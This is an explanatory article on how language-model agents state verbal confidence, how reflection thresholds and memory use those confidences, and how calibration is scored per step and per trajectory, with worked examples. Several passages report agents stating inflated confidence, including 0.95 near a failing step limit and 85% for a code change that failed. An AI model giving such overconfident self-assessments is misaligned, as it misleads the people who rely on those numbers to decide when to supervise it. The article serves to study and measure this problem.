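# Verbalised confidence in language-model agents: elicitation, calibration along a trajectory, and trajectory-level calibration error

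## Agents, verbalised confidence and calibration

A language-model agent is a system in which a language model works through a task by repeatedly choosing an action and receiving the result. Verbalised confidence is a probability that the model writes out as text during the task, such as "0.8", to express how likely it is that an answer is right or that the task will succeed. Calibration is the agreement between these probabilities and actual outcomes. If an agent is well calibrated, about 80% of the tasks to which it gives 0.8 should succeed. People can use these probabilities to decide when an agent may go ahead alone, when it should check its work and when a person should take over.

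### The agent loop

Each round starts with an observation, such as the text of a web page. The model reads the observation and what came before, writes its reasoning, and then writes an action in a format that the surrounding software can execute. The environment (the website, database or tool the agent acts on) returns a new observation, and the next round begins. *ReAct* (2022), a prompting method that later work uses as a baseline, alternates reasoning and action in this way.

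A simple example is the simulated online shop in *WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022), which has 1.18 million real products and 12,087 instructions from crowd workers. If an instruction asks for a waterproof navy jacket in size large, the agent searches and receives a list of products, clicks on one and receives its page, then selects "navy" and "large" and buys it. According to *Coarse-to-Fine Grounded Memory for LLM Agent Planning* (2025), an attempt ends when the agent buys something or reaches a step limit, and it succeeds if the purchase exactly matches the instruction.

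Each round of this kind is a step, and the full sequence of observations and actions in one attempt is a trajectory. The final outcome, written $Y$, is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails. Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, write the history available to the agent at step $t$ as

$$h_t = (o_0, a_0, \dots, o_t),$$

where each $o$ is an observation and each $a$ an action. The history usually leaves out much of what decides the outcome. An agent that has opened one product page cannot tell whether a better match sits on the next page of results, or whether the seller described the jacket correctly.

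### A probability written out as text

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, introduced the term "verbalized probability" to distinguish stated probabilities from those read from the model's internals. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each token it computes a probability for every candidate. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of that exact string. Another method shows the model its own answer and reads the probability of "True" as the next token.

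String probability is a known but flawed measure of confidence because it depends on wording. If a model could express the same claim in twenty ways, each version may have a low probability even though the model favours the claim. A false sentence can also have a high probability when each word follows naturally from the last, as in "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", an example from *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023). Many commercial models also return text without the token probabilities needed to calculate it.

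Another approach needs only text but many runs of the model. One puts the same question $M$ times and measures how often the answers $\hat{Y}_i$ agree with the answer under test, $\tilde{Y}$:

$$C_{\text{consistency}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\{\hat{Y}_i = \tilde{Y}\}.$$

Confidence can be estimated by asking a model the same question several times and measuring how often its answers agree, so seven matching answers out of ten give a confidence of 0.7. For agents this can take a lot of compute, because each repeat may mean running a whole trajectory again. It is also unclear what should count as agreement. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that two different database queries may return the same result, while two identical calls to a service may return different results once the environment has changed.

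Verbalised confidence avoids both drawbacks. The model adds a number to the text it already produces at each step, so the method works with any model that produces text. But because the number is itself generated text, it can match success rates on average without reflecting the computation that led to a particular answer.

### Scoring the confidence in a single answer

Take $n$ answers, each with a stated confidence $c_i$ and a correctness label $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The confidences are perfectly calibrated if

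$$\Pr(Y = 1 \mid c = p) = p$$

for every value $p$ that the model uses. Expected calibration error (ECE) estimates the departure from this condition. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, say 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.9 to 1.0, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers there:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|,$$

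where $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$. Lower is better, and zero means that no bin shows a gap.

Calibration alone does not make a confidence informative. If a model is right 60% of the time and attaches 0.6 to every answer, it has an ECE of zero, yet its confidence gives no hint which answers to check. What it lacks is resolution, the extent to which answers with different confidences succeed at different rates. With $\bar{y}$ for the overall share of right answers, one can write

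$$\text{Resolution} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,(\text{acc}_b - \bar{y})^2 .$$

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(c_i > c_j \mid y_i = 1, y_j = 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c_i = c_j \mid y_i = 1, y_j = 0).$$

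Random confidences would produce an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation would produce 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving every number leaves it unchanged.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)^2 .$$

The Brier score needs no bins, and lower is better. If the true chance of a right answer is $p$, the expected score for a stated confidence $c$ is $(c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$, which is smallest when $c = p$. The score is therefore strictly proper, meaning that only the true probability gives the best expected score. It responds to both calibration and resolution, and can be split into parts that correspond to them.

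These measures can diverge widely. Suppose two models each answer ten questions and get six right. The first gives a confidence of 0.6 to every answer, so its ECE is 0, its AUROC is 0.5 and its Brier score is 0.24. The second gives 0.95 to its six right answers and 0.85 to its four wrong ones. Its AUROC is 1 because it separates right from wrong perfectly, but its ECE is 0.37 with bins of width 0.1, and its Brier score is about 0.29, worse than the first model's. Someone who knew to set a threshold of 0.9 could use the second model's confidence to pick out the right answers, but anyone who read 0.85 as an 85% chance of being right would be misled.

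The example also shows a weakness of ECE, its dependence on the choice of bins. With a single bin from 0.8 to 1.0, the second model's error falls from 0.37 to 0.31 although its confidences are unchanged. Some researchers use bins of equal width and others put equal numbers of answers in each, and Lin, Lan and colleagues report that such choices can change which method scores better. Small differences in ECE between papers are therefore weak evidence of a difference in calibration.

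### From single questions to reasoning models

Early work on stated confidence dealt with single questions. Lin, Hilton and Evans trained GPT-3 to write a confidence after its answers to addition and subtraction problems, using the model's actual success rate on each type of problem as the target. The method carried over unevenly to other material. On questions with several correct answers, the written confidence had a Brier score of 0.220, better than the probability of the answer's tokens (0.374) and a constant confidence (0.341). On multiplication and division, it scored 0.155, no better than a constant confidence (0.153) and worse than the token probability (0.104).

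Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, studied confidence read from a model's probabilities. Their largest models, with up to 52 billion parameters, were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with visible lettered options. When models judged their own free-form answers, adding worked examples to the prompt improved calibration more than it improved AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The team also trained a model on trivia to predict which questions it could answer. On other subjects, its predictions still helped to identify the questions it could answer, but they were poorly calibrated.

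By 2023 the most widely used models had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training stage that favours the answers people prefer and tends to distort a model's token probabilities. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found that written confidences were often better calibrated than these probabilities. For ChatGPT on the trivia set TriviaQA, using the written number reduced ECE from 0.140 to 0.068. On science exam questions, a plain request for a number helped little (0.256 to 0.234), but asking for four guesses with a probability for each brought ECE down to 0.065. Their measure of how well confidence picks out the reliable answers barely changed, from 0.752 to 0.763. The companies did not release token probabilities, so the team estimated them from ten repeated answers, which means they were in effect comparing written confidence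 with agreement among samples.

Xiong and colleagues found systematic overconfidence across five models, including GPT-4. On grade-school mathematics, most stated values lay between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, well above the share of correct answers. Better prompts could cut ECE sharply, but telling right answers from wrong ones remained hard. Methods with access to token probabilities did slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.605 against 0.522 for those without it. These results are compatible with those of Tian and colleagues, who showed that written confidence could beat the alternative, but not that it was good in absolute terms. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, ChatGPT's plain written confidence still had an ECE of 0.389.

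These models are now old, and current ones write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) still found confidence clustered at the top of the scale in three small open models. They sampled ten responses per question, and fewer than 5% of the responses had a confidence below 0.5. Wrong answers clustered at the same high values as right ones.

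Wang and colleagues then trained one of the models, Qwen3-8B, with a reward that combined correctness with a Brier penalty, $y - (c - y)^2$. ECE fell during training, but AUROC did not rise. They attribute this to the fact that reinforcement learning adjusts only what the model tries out. A model that almost never writes 0.3 gets almost no signal about when 0.3 would have been right, so it shifts its answers among a few familiar values until its average confidence matches its accuracy. When they moved the trained model from an easier set of mathematics problems to a harder one, accuracy dropped by 39.1% and mean confidence by only 9.7%. A preliminary round of training on examples spread evenly over the confidence scale improved both calibration and separation under all five reinforcement-learning methods that they tried. These experiments do not show whether the largest commercial models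 behave in the same way.

### What changes with an agent

Unlike a wrong answer to a single question, an agent's mistake enters the history, and the model treats it as established fact at the next step. If the shopping agent misreads "water-resistant" as "waterproof", it can choose the right colour and size and still buy the wrong product. Zhang, Choubey and colleagues call this process a "Spiral of Hallucination". Even if one mistake doesn't make others more likely, small risks add up. An agent that succeeds at each step with probability 0.99, and cannot repair a failure, gets through fifty steps only about 61% of the time.

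Some of the uncertainty comes from the environment. A search tool may return stale results, an outside service may fail, and the same action can produce different observations on different days. A model that states its confidence in an action is therefore also predicting how the environment will respond. Agents can sometimes reduce this uncertainty, for example by repeating a query or checking a second source, so low confidence early on does not necessarily mean that the task will fail.

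Some evidence suggests that these difficulties affect measured calibration, although it does not separate their effect from that of question difficulty. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) had agents that write and run code state a confidence on several sets of questions. ECE was 0.121 on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, 0.454 on GPQA, which tests expert-level science, and 0.656 on the still harder HLE (Humanity's Last Exam). AUROC varied far less, at 0.655, 0.593 and 0.614 respectively. This is roughly the pattern we would expect if success rates fell with difficulty while stated confidence stayed high.

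It is also less clear what an agent's confidence refers to than it is for a single answer, where it refers to the answer being right. At step $t$ of a trajectory, "0.8" could be the chance that this step achieves its local goal, which is how Lin, Lan and colleagues define calibration for steps. It could also be the chance that the trajectory contains no critical error so far, which Zhang, Choubey and colleagues set out to estimate, or the chance that the whole task will succeed. After a well-chosen search, the first two may be close to 1 while the third is low, because the shop may not stock a matching jacket. Benchmarks normally record only final success. Labels for single steps are often missing or open to dispute, since the value of an action can depend on what happens later.

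Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, take eventual success as the target and give it a precise form, the true success probability

$$q_t = \Pr(Y = 1 \mid h_t).$$

One could measure an agent's probability of success from a given point by restarting the same agent there many times and calculating the share of continuations that succeed. This probability should fall after a harmful action and rise when the agent finds useful evidence, so confidence that goes up and down along a trajectory may be correct.

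Each trajectory has only one outcome, however many confidences the agent states along the way. If the agent writes 0.6 after its search, 0.8 on the product page and 0.95 before it buys, and the jacket turns out to be the wrong one, all three forecasts have the same outcome, 0. A hundred attempts of twenty steps each yield two thousand confidences but only a hundred outcomes. Zhang, Choubey and colleagues deal with this by reducing each trajectory to one confidence and scoring it with trajectory-level versions of ECE and the Brier score, T-ECE and T-BS. Raghu and colleagues instead keep every step's forecast and score each one against the final outcome.

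## How agents are asked for a confidence and an explanation

Zhang and colleagues get an agent to state its confidence without retraining the model. They only add a short instruction to the prompt that the model reads at every step. The agent keeps its answer in memory for later steps, and if its confidence is low, it reconsiders its action before carrying it out.

### The added instruction

The ordinary prompt contains the task, the number of steps taken so far, recent observations and actions, the current observation, and a list of the actions the environment will accept. The model must reason first and then choose one action from the list. It puts the reasoning and the action in separate pairs of tags so that the surrounding software can find them.

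The added instruction opens with "After your action, you MUST provide" and lists two items, "Your confidence level (0.0-1.0)" and "An explanation of your confidence". The explanation should cover the reasons for confidence, any concerns, information that might be missing and other actions considered. The last line forbids an empty explanation. Each step therefore produces an action, a confidence and an explanation, written $(a_t, \hat{c}_t, \hat{e}_t)$.

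The order of these items matters because a language model writes from left to right. The confidence comes after the reasoning and the action, so both can influence it, but before the explanation, which cannot influence it at that step. The explanation is therefore closer to a justification of the number than to a calculation that produces it.

Zhang and colleagues give an example from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. The agent must examine a bowl with a desk lamp, which means picking up the bowl and switching on the lamp. It goes to a desk and finds an alarm clock, a bowl and a mug, but no lamp. After two more steps inspecting the desk, it proposes the action "look" with a confidence of 0.80. It explains that it can see the bowl but does not know where the lamp is, and that looking again "is unlikely to help". The explanation is accurate, but it fits poorly with the stated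 confidence.

### Confidence in the agent's memory

An ordinary agent keeps a record of past observations and actions. Zhang and colleagues add the confidence and explanation from each step, so that at step $t$ the model reads

$$\mathcal{M}_t = \bigl[(o_0, a_0, \hat{c}_0, \hat{e}_0),\ \dots,\ (o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, \hat{c}_{t-1}, \hat{e}_{t-1})\bigr].$$

This record is called Uncertainty-Aware Memory. In a sample entry, the agent examines the desk, reports a confidence of 0.65, and explains that the lamp is not in view and might be in a closed container. At the next step, the model receives this confidence and explanation along with the observation.

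Keeping earlier doubts in memory is meant to stop the model from later treating a shaky guess as an established fact. No rule blocks any action, but Zhang and colleagues expect a model that reads its own earlier doubts to lean towards gathering information rather than committing itself. They call this a "Soft Cognitive Constraint". The memory could also have the opposite effect, because a model that was confident and wrong will later read its confidence as well as its mistake. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, quotes a survey in which Oh and colleagues observed that a growing memory makes written confidence more inflated and less reliable.

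Matsnev reuses the instruction of Zhang and colleagues almost word for word, in two versions. After each step, the software removes the confidence and explanation from the agent's history in one version and keeps them in the other. Both agents answer the same question in the same format, so comparing them separates the effect of seeing earlier answers from the effect of being asked.

### Reflection below a threshold

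The confidence also determines whether the agent acts or reflects. Zhang and colleagues set a threshold $\tau$, which is 0.85 by default and 0.95 for long research tasks. If $\hat{c}_t \geq \tau$, the agent carries out its action. Otherwise, before sending anything to the environment, it discards the proposal and starts what they call Uncertainty-Aware Reflection. In the bowl example, 0.80 is below 0.85, so the agent reflects.

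The reflection prompt contains the history, the agent's previous response, and the confidence and explanation it gave. It also contains an instruction to write a new response that "addresses the confidence concerns you mentioned", again with reasoning, an action, a confidence and an explanation. Directing the agent to its stated concerns is the main difference from simpler methods, which have an agent double-check every action. According to Zhang and colleagues, an agent without a specific concern to address often blindly confirms its action or abandons a correct one.

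The model produces three new proposals in parallel. For this it runs at a higher temperature, a setting that makes its output more varied. Each proposal can go through up to three rounds of revision if its confidence stays below the threshold. The software then gives every distinct action $a$ a score

$$S(a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \hat{c}^{(k)}\,\mathbb{1}\{a^{(k)} \equiv a\} = \frac{n_a}{N} \times \bar{c}_a,$$

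where $N = 3$, $n_a$ is the number of proposals equivalent to $a$, and $\bar{c}_a$ is their average confidence. The action with the highest score wins. Suppose two proposals are "go to shelf 1", with confidences of 0.70 and 0.75, and the third is "examine desk 1" with 0.95. The shelf scores $(0.70 + 0.75)/3 \approx 0.48$ and the desk $0.95/3 \approx 0.32$. Two moderately confident proposals that agree thus beat a single very confident one.

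In ALFWorld and WebShop, two actions count as equivalent if their text matches after minor clean-up. In the actual bowl example, the three proposals were to examine the desk again, to go to a side table and to go to a shelf. The last two both follow from the idea that the lamp must be elsewhere, but this strict rule counts them as disagreeing. With three different actions, $n_a/N$ is one third for each, so the agent took the proposal with the highest confidence, which was to go to the shelf, with a new confidence of 0.85. Research plans rarely match word for word, so for those Zhang and colleagues ask a model whether two plans follow the same strategy.

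If the agent normally sees only its last five steps and reflection does not resolve the doubt, the software loads the full history and the agent reflects again. The paper gives two different conditions for loading it. In the main text, the winning score $S(a)$ must fall below $\tau$. With three proposals and a threshold of 0.85, this happens whenever the proposals are not unanimous, because two fully confident votes out of three score only 0.67. In the appendix, the best candidate must fail to meet the threshold, so a single confident proposal could be enough to keep the full history from being loaded. Anyone who rebuilds the method has to choose one condition, and the choice affects how often the agent rereads its whole history.

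After reflection, the new action, confidence and explanation replace the old ones in memory. The stored confidence therefore comes from a model that has just been asked to resolve its own doubts, which may push the number upwards. The full log of the bowl example contains a hint of this. The agent had already reflected at the two steps before it left the desk, first replacing "examine desk 1" with "look", then "look" with "examine desk 1". Its confidence rose from 0.8 to 0.9 both times, although neither action brought it closer to the lamp.

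The third reflection led the agent to leave the desk, and a few steps later it found the lamp at a dresser and finished the task. An agent without reflection kept picking up the bowl and putting it down until it reached the fifty-step limit. Zhang and colleagues chose this single example to illustrate a success. They also describe a case where reflection did harm. An agent correctly identified a pen, began to wonder during reflection whether it was a pencil, walked away and ran out of steps.

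### What the number refers to

The instruction doesn't specify which event "your confidence level" refers to, so the model's answer could be about any of the events in this table. The numbers are illustrative answers for two of the actions the agent considered at the desk.

| Event | "look" (at the desk again) | "go to shelf 1" |
|---|---|---|
| This action is right, in the sense that it helps the task along | 0.05 | 0.90 |
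| The trajectory contains no critical error so far | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| The task will finally succeed | 0.70 | 0.75 |

If the number is about the action, it should change sharply between the two columns, since another look at the desk is almost certainly useless. If it is about critical errors, both answers should be close to 1, because the agent has broken nothing and wasted only a few steps. The chance of final success depends on how many places are left to search, how many steps are left and how well the agent usually performs, and a wasted step lowers it only slightly.

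Even a confidence in the action is somewhat ambiguous. Going to the shelf was sensible, but the lamp was not there. An evaluator could call the action right given what the agent knew, or wrong because the agent did not find the lamp.

The actual 0.80 for "look" is far too high as a rating of the action's usefulness, but reasonable as a chance of final success. In the same example, the agent without reflection wrote 0.95 for "examine bowl 1" at step 47, with two steps left and the lamp still missing. This makes little sense as a chance of final success and is more plausible as confidence that the command would work, since the agent was holding the bowl. With this wording, a model may well switch between meanings within a trajectory.

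The effect of the threshold also depends on what the confidence value means. If the model reports whether its action is useful, a value below 0.85 is a good reason to look for a better action. If it reports the chance of critical errors, the agent in the example would not reflect at all. If it reports the chance of final success, a hard task would trigger reflection at nearly every step, even where the agent had already found the best available action.

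Zhang and colleagues do define the quantity they want. They write $V_t = 1$ if the trajectory up to step $t$ is free of critical errors, and give the rule

$$\Pr(V_t = 1 \mid h_t) = \Pr(a_t \text{ correct} \mid h_t) \times \Pr(V_{t-1} = 1 \mid h_{t-1}).$$

One approach approximates confidence in the whole trajectory by multiplying the stated confidences or by taking the lowest one. Multiplication makes sense if each confidence covers only the current action. But in this approach each confidence is also meant to account for the risk built up so far, so multiplication counts the same risk twice. Suppose two actions each have a 0.9 chance of being right. A model that reports only on the current action writes 0.9 and 0.9, and the product, 0.81, is correct under the multiplication rule. A model that includes earlier risk writes 0.9 and 0.81, and the product falls to about 0.73.

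The rule also makes recovery impossible, since the result can only stay the same or fall from one step to the next, whereas the true success probability $q_t$ can rise again after a mistake. Lin and colleagues call a similar assumption the absorbing-failure convention, and point out that agents which retry a failed call or change their plan do not satisfy it. Zhang and colleagues evaluate their method by comparing the confidences with final success, so a poor score could mean either that the model estimates its chances badly or that its confidences estimate something other than the chance of final success.

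Other protocols tie the confidence to one event, though the prompt does not always state it. Matsnev's instruction is almost the same as that of Zhang and colleagues, but Matsnev interprets the number as the chance that the action moves the task towards completion. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, explicitly asks the model for its confidence that the episode will succeed, as a whole number from 0 to 100. The argument for asking about the whole episode is that long tasks usually have many valid solutions. Several actions can be correct at the same step, so the meaning of a label for a single action is unclear, but the final outcome can be labelled clearly.

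Asking explicitly about final success removes one reason for the model to rate something else, but it may still do so. In an example from *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a web-search agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It reported confidence of 70%, 65%, 60% and 55% while it tried different combinations of clues, then 85% when it opened the right person's page and 95% when it confirmed the answer. Li and colleagues interpret the early values as judgements of partial search directions that the agent later gave up. If so, 55% could be a reasonable rating of one search but a poor guide to whether the agent would find the answer.

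Low confidence can also come from the request. If a user asks for "a shirt" without giving a colour, even a skilled shopping agent can only guess. Matsnev therefore asks the model for a separate number, called request uncertainty, before it chooses an action. A value of 0 means the user has specified everything, 0.5 that at least one preference is missing, and 1 that critical details are missing. At 0.5 or above, the agent must ask the user for clarification. With a single confidence score, the agent could not indicate whether it needs a better action or a better description of the task.

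### When the question comes, and who answers it

In the protocols described so far, the agent writes its confidence in the same response as its action. This adds little text and makes the number available in time to influence the next step. But the model is judging an action it has just chosen, and Matsnev suggests that it tends to justify the action rather than criticise it. The extra questions may also distract the agent from the task. Matsnev read trajectories in which the agent reporting two numbers failed and the agent reporting one succeeded, and often found a long discussion of whether the request was clear, followed by only a brief reason for the action. Average task success was slightly lower with the extra questions.

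A separate call avoids some of these problems, because the model judges an answer it has already given. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses this method for multiple-choice questions. The model sees the question, the options and its own earlier answer, and picks one of ten labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt forbids reasoning or explanation. For an agent, a separate call takes more compute, since the model has to read the history again each time.

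Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, leave the judgement to separate agents built on the same model as the agent that does the work. The tasks come from SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming problems in real software projects. They define the target as

$$P(\text{IS}) = \Pr(\text{an agent built on model } M \text{ succeeds at the task} \mid \mathcal{I}),$$

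where IS stands for "I succeed" and $\mathcal{I}$ is the information available at the time. Since the model is always the same, changes in the estimate should come from the information and the prompt rather than from differences in ability.

Before the task, the judging agent sees the problem description and can read the code, but cannot change or run it. Kaddour and colleagues impose this restriction because an agent that tried out a solution might base its estimate on its own attempt rather than on the difficulty of the task. During the task, at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps, the judging agent receives the trajectory so far, considers whether the approach is sound and looks for signs of confusion. These points are easy to find in a finished trajectory, but an agent still working does not know how many steps it will need. After the task, the judging agent reviews the proposed code change.

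The kind of uncertainty changes once the task is done. Before the task, the estimate covers every attempt the agent might make. Afterwards, the code either works or does not, and the only uncertainty is whether the judging agent can tell. So if confidence rises from 70% before the task to 90% after it, the first estimate was not necessarily wrong.

The wording of the later review can vary too. In one version the judging agent estimates whether the change is correct, and in another it must first look for bugs, edge cases and gaps. The version with the bug search averages 23.4 steps and $0.52 per task, compared with 12.7 steps and $0.23 for the version without it. Kaddour and colleagues found that the estimates were affected both by when the agent was asked and by the instruction to find bugs.

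Reviews after the task also make it possible to define success precisely. In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026), a model judges whether a customer-service agent did what the user wanted. The prompt states that partial completion, skipped confirmations and unrequested actions count as failure. The model guesses "Yes" or "No" and gives the probability that its guess is correct. The confidence in success is that probability after a "Yes" and 1 minus that probability after a "No", so "No, 0.9" becomes 0.1. Without this conversion, a confident prediction of failure would look like a confident prediction of success.

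The prompt in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) reverses the order that Zhang and colleagues use. The model reads the complete trajectory, reasons about whether the work is correct, and then writes a percentage. In a more structured version, the model divides correctness into parts it can check, compares each part with evidence from the trajectory, and combines the results. The reasons can influence the number because they come first, but this order does not show that the number follows from them.

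### Why words rather than token probabilities

Zhang and colleagues' most practical reason for asking the model to write its confidence is that many leading models do not provide token probabilities. Matsnev adds that trained confidence estimators need labelled trajectories and often access to the model's internals.

They also argue that token probabilities measure the wrong thing, because a model can be almost certain that the next word is "the" while being unsure about the fact that follows. Averaging the probabilities over hundreds of tokens of reasoning may hide a single doubtful claim. In their view, a written confidence summarises the whole step. This is plausible, but their experiments do not test it, since none of their baselines takes its confidence from token probabilities.

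Evidence from other studies is mixed on whether written confidence predicts success better than token probabilities do. Li and colleagues studied five open models with 27 billion to one trillion parameters, and found that written confidence at the last step separated success from failure better than four measures based on token probabilities. Hathidara found that average token uncertainty was the better predictor for an untrained model with 7 billion parameters in all three environments. The tasks also differed, and Hathidara used confidences from every step rather than only the last, so model size may not fully explain the difference.

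The third reason is that a number can only tell the agent to stop, while words can also indicate what to fix.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on a model that can express uncertainty, and that this ability weakens in models with fewer than 7 billion parameters. Small models may also fail to follow the requested format. In one of Hathidara's tests on WebShop, the untrained model gave a readable confidence value in only 8% of its responses. The software replaced missing values with 0.5. This creates many ties, which pull AUROC towards 0.5, so a result near chance may reflect missing values as much as poor judgement.

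Zhang and colleagues also estimate that reflection takes roughly 0.5 to 2 seconds per intervention, which may be too slow for a live conversation. They use the same threshold for every step of a task, although a wrong search is usually easier to repair than a wrong final answer. They suggest varying the threshold with the type of action and the remaining budget, but leave this to future work.

### What the explanation adds

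One of their research examples shows what the explanation adds to the score. A user asks about the incomes of nine social strata in China in 2025, with a focus on the middle class. The agent drafts four searches and states a confidence of 0.9, below the threshold of 0.95. It explains that institutions define the strata differently, that official figures for 2025 may not be out yet, and that the plan leaves out differences between regions and industries. The revised plan uses an academic search tool for the definitions and adds a search on regions and industries, and the confidence rises to 0.95. The score alone would also have triggered reflection, but it would not have identified these gaps.

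The explanation's share of the benefit is less certain. Reflection also gives the model its previous response to reread, three new attempts and a vote among them, and any of these could improve the plan. A direct test would run the same reflection without the explanation, or with one taken from an unrelated step, but the experiments of Zhang and colleagues do not include such a test. They describe a version of the memory that keeps the confidence and drops the explanation, but do not report how it compares with the version that keeps both.

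An explanation can help a person supervising an agent even if it does not improve the agent's own decisions. Kaddour and colleagues describe a code change meant to make a library website return an additional identifier. A judging agent with the ordinary prompt gave the change an 85% chance of success, noting that it resembled existing code. Another, told to find problems, gave it 25% and named a function that would still leave the identifier out. The change failed. A programmer could check the second explanation in a minute but would find little to check in the first.

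An explanation can be accurate about the task, about the model, or both. Its accuracy about the task can be checked against the record. The agent in ALFWorld wrote that it saw no lamp on the desk, and the observation confirms this. An explanation is accurate about the model if the stated reasons actually produced the number. Zhang and colleagues do not test this, and their format does not ensure it, because the model writes the number first. It could output 0.80 habitually and then generate doubts to match. A test would have to change the reasoning that comes before the number and check whether the number changes too.

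## How trajectory-level calibration error and Brier scores are computed

We can compare an agent's confidence with the outcome even if its explanation played no part in producing that confidence. Zhang and colleagues make this comparison for whole trajectories, after reducing each trajectory's step confidences to a single value. They argue that ordinary ECE is poorly suited to long tasks because one failed step can ruin a trajectory, however confident the agent was at the other steps.

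### One number per trajectory

Suppose that trajectory $i$ has $T_i$ steps and that the agent states the confidences $\hat{c}_{i,1}, \dots, \hat{c}_{i,T_i}$. An aggregator, written $\Phi$, turns them into one number:

$$C_i = \Phi(\hat{c}_{i,1}, \dots, \hat{c}_{i,T_i}).$$

Zhang and colleagues also write $\Phi$ for the prompt that elicits the confidences, but that use has no bearing on the scores. They compare three aggregators:

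$$\Phi_{\text{last}} = \hat{c}_{i,T_i}, \qquad \Phi_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\hat{c}_{i,t}, \qquad \Phi_{\min} = \min_{t}\,\hat{c}_{i,t}.$$

Taking the last confidence assumes that reliability depends only on the final decision. This suits a shopping agent that ends its attempt with a purchase, because by then it has seen everything it will see. It is less suitable for an agent that runs out of steps. In the ALFWorld example with the bowl and the lamp, the agent without reflection wrote its last confidence, 0.85, while examining the same desk yet again.

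The average confidence across a trajectory is meant to describe the quality of the whole process. It weights every step equally, so a brief but serious doubt barely changes it in a long trajectory. If an agent's confidence drops from 0.9 to 0.4 at one step out of fifty, the average falls by only 0.01.

Zhang and colleagues justify using the minimum with a "Weakest Link Principle", which holds that a trajectory is only as reliable as its most uncertain step. This makes sense when every step has to go right, but less sense when the agent can resolve a doubt. If an agent is unsure where the lamp is and then finds it, the minimum stays low.

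The failed fifty-step run gives 0.85 for the last confidence, 0.80 for the average and 0.65 for the minimum. All three are too high for a failure, though the minimum is the least wrong. The choice of aggregator can also change which of two trajectories looks safer. If one agent states 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9 and another states 0.7 three times, the first looks safer by its last confidence and the second by its minimum, while their averages are equal.

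### From trajectories to scores

The scores also need an outcome $Y_i$ of 1 or 0, which some tasks do not provide. Zhang and colleagues also use DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research tasks in which a judge model grades each report on a scale. They report trajectory-level calibration only for ALFWorld and WebShop.

The trajectory-level expected calibration error, T-ECE, is ECE with trajectories in place of answers. One sorts the $N$ trajectories into $M$ bins $\mathcal{B}_1, \dots, \mathcal{B}_M$ by their aggregated confidence, then weights and adds up the gaps as before:

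$$\text{T-ECE}_\Phi = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|\mathcal{B}_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(\mathcal{B}_m) - \text{conf}(\mathcal{B}_m)\,\bigr|.$$

Here $\text{acc}$ is the mean of $Y_i$ in the bin and $\text{conf}$ is the mean of $C_i$. Empty bins contribute nothing.

The trajectory Brier score, T-BS, likewise uses the aggregated confidence:

$$\text{T-BS}_\Phi = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(C_i - Y_i)^2.$$

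Both scores have the aggregator as a subscript because the same trajectories score differently under each aggregator. T-BS is strictly proper for the aggregated confidence but not for the step confidences that went into it, which is one reason Raghu and colleagues score every step instead.

### A worked example

Ten attempts at a shopping task illustrate the arithmetic. In each attempt, the agent states its confidence after searching, on the product page and before buying. In five attempts (group A), it states 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9, and four succeed, giving a success rate of 0.80. In the other five (group B), it states 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6, and two succeed, giving a success rate of 0.40. The two groups fall into separate bins. In the table, a plus sign means that confidence exceeds the success rate.

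| Aggregator | Confidence, A | Confidence, B | Gap, A | Gap, B | T-ECE | T-BS | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.90 | 0.60 | +0.10 | +0.20 | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.708 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.00 | +0.20 | 0.10 | 0.220 | 0.708 |
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.20 | −0.10 | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.708 |

With the last confidence, each group holds half of the trajectories, so T-ECE is $0.5 \times 0.10 + 0.5 \times 0.20 = 0.15$. For T-BS, the squared error in group A is 0.01 for each of the four successes and 0.81 for the one failure. In group B, it is 0.16 for each of the two successes and 0.36 for each of the three failures. The ten errors add up to 2.25, so T-BS, their mean, is 0.225.

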